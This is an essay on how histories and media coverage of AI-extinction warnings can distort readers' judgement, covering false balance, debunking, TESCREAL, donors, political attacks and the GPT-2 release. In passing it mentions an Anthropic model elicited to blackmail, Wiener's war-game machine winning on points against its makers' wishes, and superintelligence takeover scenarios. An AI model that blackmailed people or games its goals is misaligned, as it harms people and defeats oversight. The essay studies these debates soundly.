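In the 2000s the people warning of an AI catastrophe mostly worked outside AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, had co-founded the small organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nick Bostrom was a philosopher. The people who built AI gave little weight to their views.

In the following decade, well-known technologists publicly dismissed the idea. The bibliography of *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) includes Jaron Lanier's "The Myth of AI" (2014) and Peter Voss's "AI Safety Research: A Road to Nowhere" (2016). It also lists a 2016 reply by Stuart Russell, with a title beginning "Yes, We Are Worried". Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, which made him harder to dismiss than a philosopher.

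AI researchers as a group may never have been as dismissive as those titles suggest. Grace notes that the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, and the 2023 survey both found a median estimate of 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome. If those surveys are any guide, the typical researcher's estimate hardly moved in seven years, even as the set of people willing to warn in public changed.

In May 2023 hundreds of people signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent could both sign. But after it appeared, it was no longer plausible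 to say that only outsiders were worried. By 2026 the people who were worried had high standing among AI researchers, but they had not won the argument. Yann LeCun, as eminent as Hinton and Bengio, still called an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Governments changed their minds faster. They made AI safety a focus of international conferences in 2023 and 2024, but a Brookings commentary says policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025 and tended to dismiss such concerns as overblown. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This showed that officials took powerful AI seriously, although export controls address who gets a model, not the risk of losing control of it. In September Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called his colleagues to a briefing on the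 dangers. Policymakers in Washington were hearing the warning by then, but they hadn't made it settled policy.

The press gave the warning attention before giving it much trust. In 2023 an editorial in Nature complained that doomsday talk was dominating debate about AI and helping technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. In September 2026, when Coxon's resignation post had drawn over 110 million views, Axios reported that extinction had become a serious question for lawmakers and investors. Many people still saw Hubinger's support for Coxon as a blunder or as "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares.

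If even-handed studies tend to help the side with less cognitive authority, one written in 2005 would probably have helped the people warning about AI risk. It is harder to say whom one would help in 2026, because AI researchers who think doom is possible have more standing among their peers than both those who are sure of it and those who call it science fiction. A historian would have to decide which disagreement the book was about before predicting who would quote it.

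### The dispute over "The AI Doc"

The film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which reached cinemas in March 2026, made the argument about false balance public. In it, the director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, wants to know whether AI will ruin his child's future. He interviews people who expect extinction, people who expect a golden age, critics of AI's present harms and the heads of several AI companies. Fortune (2026) describes the film as swinging between despair and elation.

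In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that the film only looks balanced. She calls it false balance to put Fei-Fei Li, "a pioneering computer scientist", next to Yudkowsky, whom she describes as having written "a Harry Potter fanfic".

Weiss-Blatt doesn't cite a survey or any other measure of what experts think. She also describes Li by her best credential and Yudkowsky by his least relevant one, his fan fiction, though he has spent more than twenty years on the question the film is about. Her criticism is fair if it concerns his near-certainty that superhuman AI would kill everyone, which few AI researchers share, but not if it concerns the view that extinction is a real possibility. Roher could have chosen Hinton, a Nobel laureate, to represent that view alongside Li.

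Weiss-Blatt's criticism of the film's middle ground is better. Tristan Harris, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, appears as a moderate between the doomers and the enthusiasts, and the film ends with his call to action. Weiss-Blatt reports that his organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. A film-maker can make almost anyone look moderate by choosing the people on either side. Weiss-Blatt also lists factual errors. For example, the film claims that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail on its own, but by her account researchers had worked through hundreds of prompts to get that result. Errors like this would mislead viewers even if the film gave each side equal time.

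The blogger thezvi, reviewing the same film in *Movie Review*, thought the enthusiasts were the ones with nothing to offer. In this account, they argued that technology had been good before and so would be good again. Thezvi writes that viewers could see "there is no debate", because nobody has a good argument that there is nothing to worry about. On this view, coverage that presents the enthusiasts as a serious opposing side gives them too much credit. The review still praises the film for giving them a fair chance to speak, which showed their lack of arguments. It also concedes that there are better arguments for a low risk that nobody in the film made, so the weakness may lie in Roher's choice of guests.

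Weiss-Blatt relies on scientific standing and assumes that established scientists regard the fear of extinction as baseless. The review relies instead on the arguments themselves, so a count of experts couldn't refute it, but readers have to accept its judgement of those arguments before agreeing that the coverage is unfair.

Both camps also compare the AI debate to the climate debate. Harris told the Associated Press he hoped the film would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary, did for global warming, which likens the people warning about AI to climate scientists. Weiss-Blatt's charge of false balance likens them to climate deniers. The 2023 survey supports neither comparison, because researchers who gave extinction a 5 per cent chance were neither confirming the danger nor denying it.

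## How can even-handed history help people dismiss a warranted warning?

Readers who can't check the technical arguments about AI risk rely on who finds them convincing, so if Geoffrey Hinton is worried, that seems a reason to worry too. A history can take this reason away by showing that some of the worried people grew up on science fiction, that their warnings resemble old prophecies of the end of the world, that rich donors paid to spread those warnings, and that worrying now brings some people jobs and status. Many readers will conclude that nothing else supports the worry, even if the historian never suggested this.

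An even-handed historian would tell similar stories about the sceptics. Whether that undoes the harm depends on what readers should conclude from a belief's origins.

### When origins count against a belief

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by what supports it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is poor evidence about benzene, but chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves in experiments. Anyone who rejected the ring because of the dream would commit the genetic fallacy.

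Sometimes a belief's origins do matter. A kitchen clock that stopped last week at ten past three would show ten past three at any hour, so it gives no evidence of the time. A debunking explanation suggests that a belief is similar, because people would hold it whether or not it were true. But a stopped clock doesn't show that the time *isn't* ten past three, so anyone who was relying on it should go back to whatever they would have guessed without it.

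Most stories about the origins of a belief fall short of this standard. If a foundation pays researchers to call AI dangerous and would sack them for saying anything else, we learn very little from their warnings. But if it hires people who were already worried, their belief has the same grounds as before. The money lets more people give warnings and reach a wider audience, which is a good reason not to judge the danger by counting them. The influence of science fiction is an even weaker reason to dismiss the belief, because a novel can make someone think of a danger without making them believe in it.

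### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much a reader's estimate of the danger depends on whose belief the reader discounts. Suppose the reader has looked at the arguments and puts the chance that the danger is real at 10 per cent, then considers what two groups of experts believe. The warners are three times as likely to believe in the danger if it is real as if it isn't, and the sceptics are half as likely to disbelieve in it if it is real as if it isn't.

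Imagine 1,000 alleged dangers, of which 100 are real. Warners raise the alarm about 60 of the real ones and 180 of the other 900. Sceptics dismiss 40 of the real ones and 720 of the others. If the two groups judge each danger independently, warners will raise the alarm and sceptics will dismiss it for 24 real dangers and 144 false ones. A danger that divides the experts this way therefore has about a 14 per cent chance (24 in 168) of being real.

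If a history persuades the reader that one group, or both, would have believed the same thing whatever the truth, the reader should ignore that group's opinion.

| Whose belief the reader ignores | Real dangers left to consider | False ones left | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 24 | 144 | 14% |
| The warners' | 40 | 720 | 5% |
| The sceptics' | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Both groups' | 100 | 900 | 10% |

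The same calculation is quicker in odds. The reader starts at 1 to 9, multiplies by 3 for the warners and by a half for the sceptics, and gets 1 to 6. A reader who ignores one group leaves out its multiplier.

A historian can therefore move the reader to 5 per cent by debunking only the believers, or to 25 per cent by debunking only the sceptics. Debunking both returns the reader to 10 per cent. None of these cases justifies an estimate of zero, so a reader who dismisses the warning entirely because its believers had odd reasons for it is making a mistake, however the historian treated the sceptics.

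The example assumes that warners and sceptics form their beliefs independently, but they read the same papers and argue with one another, and many people on each side have simply picked up their colleagues' opinion. It also assumes that a history debunks a belief completely, which is rare. Suppose a history leaves the warners' belief twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, down from three times, and doesn't change the weight of the sceptics' belief. The reader's estimate then drops only from 14 per cent to 10. The example also requires a starting estimate that rests on something other than the two groups' beliefs. Here it rests on the arguments, which a history of the people who made them doesn't change.

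Even-handed debunking can still do harm. In the example, it lowered the reader's estimate from 14 per cent to 10 because the warners were better judges than the sceptics, so ignoring both sides discarded more evidence for the danger than against it. If the sceptics had been the better judges, and a quarter as likely to disbelieve in a real danger as in a false one, the estimate would have risen from about 8 per cent to 10. Debunking everybody hurts whichever side has responded better to the evidence, and when a warning is warranted, that is likely to be the side giving it.

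The harm comes from assuming in advance that both sides must turn out equally debunked, which Bloor's symmetry rule doesn't require. A historian who looks for money, habit and evidence behind every belief may find that evidence explains much of one side's belief and little of the other's.

### AI risk as religion

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes six stages that recur in prophecies of the end of the world: the world is in a bad state, a prophet gives warning, people suffer trials, humanity comes close to destruction, someone steps in, and a perfect age begins. Thelot finds the same stages in talk about AI: human bodies and minds are flawed, technologists promise to free us from them, people lose their jobs, a superintelligence threatens to kill everyone, researchers learn to control it, and abundance follows. Thelot concludes from these similarities that talk of an AI catastrophe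 is "of less concern in the making of policy" and mainly worth studying for the old, buried fears behind it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, as one of Thelot's own examples helps to show. To illustrate how the fifth stage works in a story without gods, Thelot imagines scientists who discover at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the earth, and one probably killed off the dinosaurs. Astronomers who watch for the next one are doing useful work, even though their story fits the template. To debunk the AI warnings, Thelot would have to show that people would have given those warnings no matter what they had learned about AI.

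The template also fits some of the warners badly. Thelot writes that in both religion and AI the cataclysm is necessary for paradise to arrive, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want to prevent the cataclysm. They think superintelligence would have a more than 95 per cent chance of killing everyone, and they want people to stop building it. Thelot is right that some hope of paradise remains, since Yudkowsky still thinks humanity will need a friendly superintelligence to settle other galaxies.

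Thelot makes a better argument from a Wikipedia list of more than 200 failed dates for the apocalypse. Anyone who has heard 200 false alarms should start with a low estimate of the chance that the next alarm is real. But most of the prophets on the list relied on scripture, so we can learn little from their record about people who rely on arguments about software. The list also could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

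Thelot also has a reason to write that holds whether or not the danger is real. The people who imagine these futures are mostly rich Western men, and Thelot asks who else will get a place in them, given that facial recognition already misidentifies black and brown faces and hiring software excludes disabled applicants.

Thelot treats optimists much like doomers in the essay, seeing the optimists' digital heaven as part of the same religious story. But Thelot doesn't explain why some people doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence. A symmetric historian could easily find a religious explanation for that doubt. René Descartes argued in 1637 that no machine could handle every situation in life as human reason can, and he thought God had given people an immaterial soul.

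In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, used the comparison with religion in an argument about policy. In an essay on the firm's website, he copied out Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, inserted references to AI, and declared AI risk an apocalypse cult. He said its members included wealthy donors and professionals who were "paid to be doomers", and that their beliefs should not influence the future of laws and society. He told Fortune (2023) that he had stepped in because hysteria was taking over policymaking.

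Andreessen concedes in the essay that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". He also argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it can't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. Readers can assess this argument without knowing anything about cults. For example, a chess program can beat people who are trying to win, even though it isn't alive.

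Andreessen doesn't apply his test to himself. By that test, an investment in AI is as much a reason to discount someone's reassurance as a grant is to discount someone's warning. In the worked example, a reader who accepted only Andreessen's half of the story would lower their estimate to 5 per cent.

### The TESCREAL bundle

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru give a more elaborate account. They use "TESCREAL", Torres's acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are versions of the hope that technology will remake humanity and carry it into space. Rationalists try to improve how people reason, effective altruists use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

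In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that these movements form a single bundle. Torres says this bundle helps explain both why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and why other people expect it to kill everyone. The same people appear in different parts of the bundle. Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both early extropians, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded two organisations that deal with existential risk. Torres also traces the bundle back to eugenics. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society, and Bostrom has listed less intelligent people having more children as a possible existential risk.

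Torres thinks all this matters because people who believe that trillions of future lives are at stake may feel entitled to do almost anything to protect them. Yudkowsky, for example, has argued that stopping AGI would be worth the risk of a nuclear war. Torres's point is a serious criticism of what some people who warn about AI would permit, but it has little bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence.

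This account is fairer than Andreessen's, because Torres traces people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up to the same origins. Torres places Andreessen, who called AI risk a cult, in the same secular religion as Yudkowsky. Andreessen himself put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

That fairness weakens the genealogy as a debunking explanation. If one set of ideas led Yudkowsky to expect extinction and Andreessen to expect abundance, those ideas can't explain why either of them expects what he does. Yudkowsky first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, and changed his mind after studying AI more closely. The shared background may explain why both men think AI is important.

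Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, also concedes that the label TESCREAL can help an outsider see what different groups share. Democrats and Republicans would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan thinks Torres acts as if anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs must hold them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

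Brennan thinks the real disagreement is "about factual matters". Someone who believes that AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about it, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Brennan adds that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it", which goes a little too far. A longtermist has a special reason to care about a 1 per cent chance of extinction, because so many future people would never live. But the genealogy mostly explains why people care about a small chance of extinction, rather than why some think the chance is large.

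Torres and Gebru don't use their account to argue that AGI would be safe. The abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, includes an engineering argument that nobody can properly test a system as undefined as AGI for safety. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an answer to why companies are trying to build AGI. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Yudkowsky wants much the same thing for different reasons.

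This history offers little explanation of why some people reject the whole bundle. Torres, a former longtermist, is one of them. A symmetric historian would ask why people leave such movements as well as why they join.

### Donors and effective altruists

Accounts centred on money usually cast effective altruism as the villain. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and the oligarchy they wanted to build. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, traces the rationalists from their salvation stories through their funding to their influence in government. Duncan thinks this history matters because the movement's alumni now ask the public to trust them about AI. It is reasonable to question the record of people who ask for trust, and a bad record is a reason to check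 their arguments more carefully or have someone else check them.

Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that groups linked to effective altruism have funded AI safety research for years. One of them, Open Philanthropy, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Scribner also notes that Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although neither Dario Amodei, who runs the company, nor Daniela Amodei, its president, has identified as an effective altruist. Some of the money supposedly spent on spreading fear of AI therefore went to people who were building it.

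Donors can't have caused the belief that AI is dangerous, because it existed before they took an interest in it. The blog post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) answers the writer Ted Chiang, who had traced the fear of AI to Silicon Valley. It names Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, then probably living in Chicago, as the theory's originators, and points out that the philosopher David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. Alan Turing had voiced a version of the worry decades earlier. Donors may well explain, though, how the belief spread and why so many people now work on it.

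Sceptics of AI risk may have financial interests too. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration opposes regulation partly because it fears a slowdown would sink the American stock market, which AI shares have pushed up. Anyone who owns those shares has a financial interest in the public being reassured about AI. A history that covers the donors behind AI warnings but omits this interest is one-sided, even if its figures are accurate.

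People who believe in AI risk write one-sided accounts too. *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey, sorts sceptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". It sets out in its introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", though it later concedes that nobody can say in good faith whether a given sceptic has an ulterior motive. The survey also answers many of the arguments directly. But a reader who took from it only the account of the sceptics' errors and motives would be ignoring only the sceptics, which in the worked example means going up to 25 per cent.

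### From one insult to a government campaign

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, considered whether people might use scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool. He distinguished sceptics who want to understand the question better from people who express doubt for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation. He didn't take a side on superintelligence and acknowledged that political scepticism could do good if the sceptics were right or the proposed rules were bad.

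Baum found only hints of it at the time. Nobody was paying for advertisements, and hardly anyone was attacking the worried scholars personally. The exception was Oren Etzioni, who had quoted a comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump and then apologised for it. Some academics had a motive to play down superintelligence, because exaggerated promises had cost their field funding before. In 1973, for instance, a critical report led the British Science Research Council to sharply cut its support for AI. A few technology executives were publicly sceptical too, but Baum could only guess at their reasons.

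He expected a serious campaign to work well if one ever began. The people building the technology know the most about the risk, as if tobacco agronomists had done the research on cancer. The uncertainty would also be unusually hard to resolve, because no one can safely run the experiment. Some of the companies involved also own the search engines and social networks where people would look for answers.

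The personal attacks have since become common. Andreessen's essay came five years after Baum's paper, and in September 2026 the United States government joined in. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and several leading figures in AI had called for slower development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that Trump called fears of AI a hoax and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary in the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration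 was also casting effective altruists as the enemy in a series of memes.

These officials explained where the warnings came from in order to reject the rules the warners wanted. Forlini writes that opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit the wider anxiety about AI "before it hardens into legislation".

Baum had mainly worried about companies, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those giving the warnings, and the attacks came from an investor and then from the government. He had also suggested that companies might express concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment. That remains possible, although it would be strange for companies to call for a slowdown if they wanted to avoid one.

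It isn't clear that the campaign worked. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. Coxon's resignation was in the news at the same time, so we can't tell from the poll whether the attacks failed or kept the number from being higher.

Other writers have told similar stories but want something different. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that ignores the risk of drones hitting passenger jets and instead pays "oddball drone bloggers" to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly them. Greenwood mocks the warners but seems to want the slow, boring kind of regulation that drones got. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, uses the word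 "cult" for any belief that AGI is coming, including the version SpaceX used to attract investors, and asks why people are betting the economy on it. Torres and Andreessen both call the warners religious, yet Torres wants a moratorium and Andreessen wants no new restrictions, so an account of where a belief came from doesn't settle what anyone should do about it.

Anyone can turn an even-handed history into a slogan by quoting half of it, though none of the officials needed one to write theirs. The essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* compares the case for doom with the rival view that AI is a normal technology to which people will adapt. It treats both as worldviews with their own assumptions and values, and compares switching between them to seeing a picture first as a rabbit and then as a duck. The essay is fairly symmetric, but its title mentions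 only the doomers, so people who share the title without reading further pass on a one-sided debunking.

### "Nobody knows" as a reason to wait

Even a reader who finishes an even-handed history and works out the probabilities correctly may still make the wrong decision. The historian hasn't given a verdict and both sides had motives, so the reader decides to keep an open mind, which in practice often means leaving things as they are.

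Suppose the owner of a rusty balcony hears that the surveyor who warns about it is an anxious man who sells repairs, and that the caretaker who calls it safe is lazy. The owner discounts both opinions and returns to a starting estimate of a 10 per cent chance of collapse. A collapse would cost £500,000, so the expected loss is £50,000, and a repair that removes the danger would cost £5,000. The owner should pay for the repair, and it would be worth paying for even if the chance were 5 per cent. If the owner says "nobody really knows" and keeps holding parties on the balcony, the mistake is treating an uncertain danger as no danger, whatever the motives of the surveyor and the caretaker.

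The estimate matters more when precautions are expensive. If the repair cost £40,000, it would be worth doing at a 10 per cent risk but not at 5, so a one-sided history could change the decision. Precautions against AI risk may also have large downsides. Andreessen thinks slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and if he is right, a reader can't assume that caution is the safe choice.

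Who benefits from doubt depends on who has the burden of proof. A company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it, so doubt keeps the drug off the market. But if a company may build more capable AI until someone stops it, doubt lets it continue. In that case, readers who suspend judgement help whoever gains from delayed action, even without agreeing with them. Tobacco companies understood this when they set out to keep people unsure whether smoking causes cancer.

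Some people treat uncertainty about AI as a reason not to worry. *AI Risk Skepticism* has a section on such arguments and replies that "'hard to predict' is not equivalent to 'impossible to prepare for'". Andreessen comes close to making one when he asks what would falsify the warnings and treats the lack of an answer as a reason to reject restrictions. Baum argued against waiting until the uncertainty is resolved, because by then it could be too late.

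These arguments come from people who already had a position, so they don't show how an even-handed history affects someone without one. The experiments on false balance offer a small clue. The contrarian in Imundo and Rapp's experiments swayed readers even when he had no expertise, which suggests that readers don't always discount a speaker when they learn something unflattering about his background. They may be just as slow to discount the worried philosopher with the rich donor.

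A more direct test would give everyone the same arguments about AI risk, then give some readers a history of the warners, some a history of the sceptics, some a history of both, and some no history. Researchers would need to ask both how likely a catastrophe is and whether to pay for precautions now, because people who read the history of both might give the same probability as those who read no history and still be less willing to pay.

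## How can even-handed history lend credit to an unwarranted warning?

A historian who treats every warning fairly may make a bad one look better than it is. The historian might present a fringe claim as part of a serious dispute, trace it back to famous scientists, or leave out its failed predictions.

### A place in the dispute

Parapsychologists welcomed Collins and Pinch's neutral study because it treated them as one side of a scientific argument. Neutral histories of AI risk could give the most extreme claims about it the same standing.

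New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* retells an episode from LessWrong, the web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. A user suggested that a future AI might punish people who hadn't helped to build it by torturing them forever in a simulated hell. Yudkowsky deleted the post and said the idea had given several members nightmares. An even-handed historian would look for the reasons and circumstances that led some readers to take this seriously and others to laugh. That is reasonable research, but readers who see a whole chapter on the episode may conclude that experts were divided over whether the threat was real.

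Extreme claims also gain credibility when a historian sorts everyone into believers and sceptics. If the historian calls both Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton "believers", Hinton's Nobel prize makes Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction seem more authoritative, though Hinton's estimate of the risk is far lower. The historian can prevent this by reporting what each of them claims.

Scientists and academic journals do more than historians to give such claims standing, though. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that well-known scientists gave the idea of existential risk "considerable legitimacy" by signing public letters about it. They also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers, expecting that editors had held them to high standards, and found many bold claims with little support. One paper assumed that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality".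 The review is one-sided because it leaves out papers that assume people will keep control of AI, and those may also be poorly supported.

### Famous forerunners

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good were eminent mathematicians who thought about intelligent machines before almost anyone else. A warning that seems to trace back to them can look like an old insight that others were slow to accept, even though the three men claimed different things.

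In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing asked his audience to assume for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He expected them to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and at some stage "to take control", as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. He was partly teasing intellectuals, who he thought would fear for their jobs. He promised them plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. In a BBC talk the same year he was more serious and said the prospect could give people anxiety, but he thought it might be as much as a thousand years away. He didn't predict in either talk that the machines would kill anyone.

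Wiener worried about machines that did what people had literally asked for. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a machine that learned to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning didn't match what people wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country to win on points. He compared it to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water, can't stop it, and nearly drowns. Wiener's machine would be dangerous if it acted too fast for anyone to correct it, even if it weren't cleverer than people in general.

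Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine much cleverer than any person could design even better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. But Good's article begins by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine *early*, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky recommends. Good also thought someone would probably build one in the twentieth century. According to the writer James Barrat, he later suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

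Nick Bostrom's argument needs a machine that 
far outstrips people, as in Good, and that pursues the wrong goal, as in Wiener. This combination may well be sound, but it needs its own support because neither man argued for all of it. Turing's record in computing is a reason to take his guesses seriously, but it can't support a claim about extinction this decade, because he made no such guess.

People in the AI safety movement use these forerunners with varying care. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, finds a "strong overlap" between passages in Wiener and the forum's themes. The overlap is real, since Wiener and the forum's writers both worry about stating a goal badly. But anyone who searches old articles for sentences that resemble their own views will find some, and readers who see only those sentences can't tell what else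 the writer believed.

The physicist Michael Nielsen is more careful with another forerunner, the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in 1955 whether humanity could survive technology. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) applies this argument to superintelligence but admits that von Neumann's concrete concerns were mostly nuclear weapons and climate control. He also quotes passages that suit a warning less well, in which von Neumann says that most "first guesses" about such changes were wrong and that humanity seemed to have an inborn ability to come through.

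Sceptics also use the history of AI warnings. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces the scenario *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* back to Good and Bostrom, then tests each step of the argument they share. The long history that makes the new warnings look wise on LessWrong makes them look second-hand in this paper.

### Failed predictions

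Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and it didn't arrive. A historian can report this without breaking David Bloor's symmetry rule, which only rules out writing that Good held his belief *because* it was false. But a historian who wanted to treat Good's idea with respect might misread the rule and leave out the missed deadline.

The failure of Good's prediction in 2000 couldn't have caused a belief in 1965, but it could affect what people believed afterwards. A historian who leaves it out can't properly explain why some people lost interest in the idea and others moved the date. Reassurances should be treated the same way, so a history that records that Good was too early should also record how poor Andrew Ng's guess of centuries now looks.

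### GPT-2: false alarm or reasonable precaution?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for a page or more, often convincingly. It published a small version but withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four feared misuses: misleading news, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. It doesn't mention extinction. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

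OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, sounded more worried in MIT Technology Review's *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish*, where he said his colleagues had found it easy to generate "malicious-esque content". The press went further. The headline of Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, credited OpenAI with the phrase "too dangerous to release", which does not appear in its post. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still put the phrase in quotation marks as OpenAI's verdict.

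*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that week that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. They said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity. EFF, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake text had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

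OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, its staff watched online forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report that they found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but nobody doing it, and that the talk had died down by mid-May. They thought press coverage had prompted the talk, which means the alarm about misuse had created some of the interest in it.

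The monitoring couldn't show Solaiman and colleagues what skilled criminals or intelligence agencies were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Tests by outside partners showed that some of the fears were realistic. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.72 for text from the version released in August. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites that small difference as a reason to publish the full model, and reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, students at Brown University had published a similar model.

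The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) treated the warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm on the day of the full release. OpenAI later adopted much of this view. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) calls its handling of GPT-2 "outsized caution" that came from expecting artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, goes further in *Our principles* (2026), calling the fear "a misplaced worry", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to release models step by step and learn from how people use them.

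Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that he replied that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it. Brundage feared that the company was setting a burden of proof that would let it "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Brundage was defending his own work and OpenAI had products to release.

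OpenAI's delay of the full GPT-2 release can be read as a false alarm or as a reasonable precaution, and both readings persist partly because they answer different questions. "False alarm" describes what happened, while "reasonable precaution" describes what OpenAI had reason to do in February 2019, so the lack of visible misuse can't refute the second reading. The delay also gave people nine months to prepare for the full model, and nobody can now test what an immediate release would have done. But the full release was at least a partial test, and the feared flood of fake text from GPT-2 didn't follow, which suggests that the danger from that model had been small all along.

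OpenAI's written warning that models like GPT-2 could make fake content cheaper to produce was warranted. Its later models did make it cheaper, and since 2024 the company has reported shutting down propaganda campaigns that used them. Nothing OpenAI published warranted the press's version of the warning, that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

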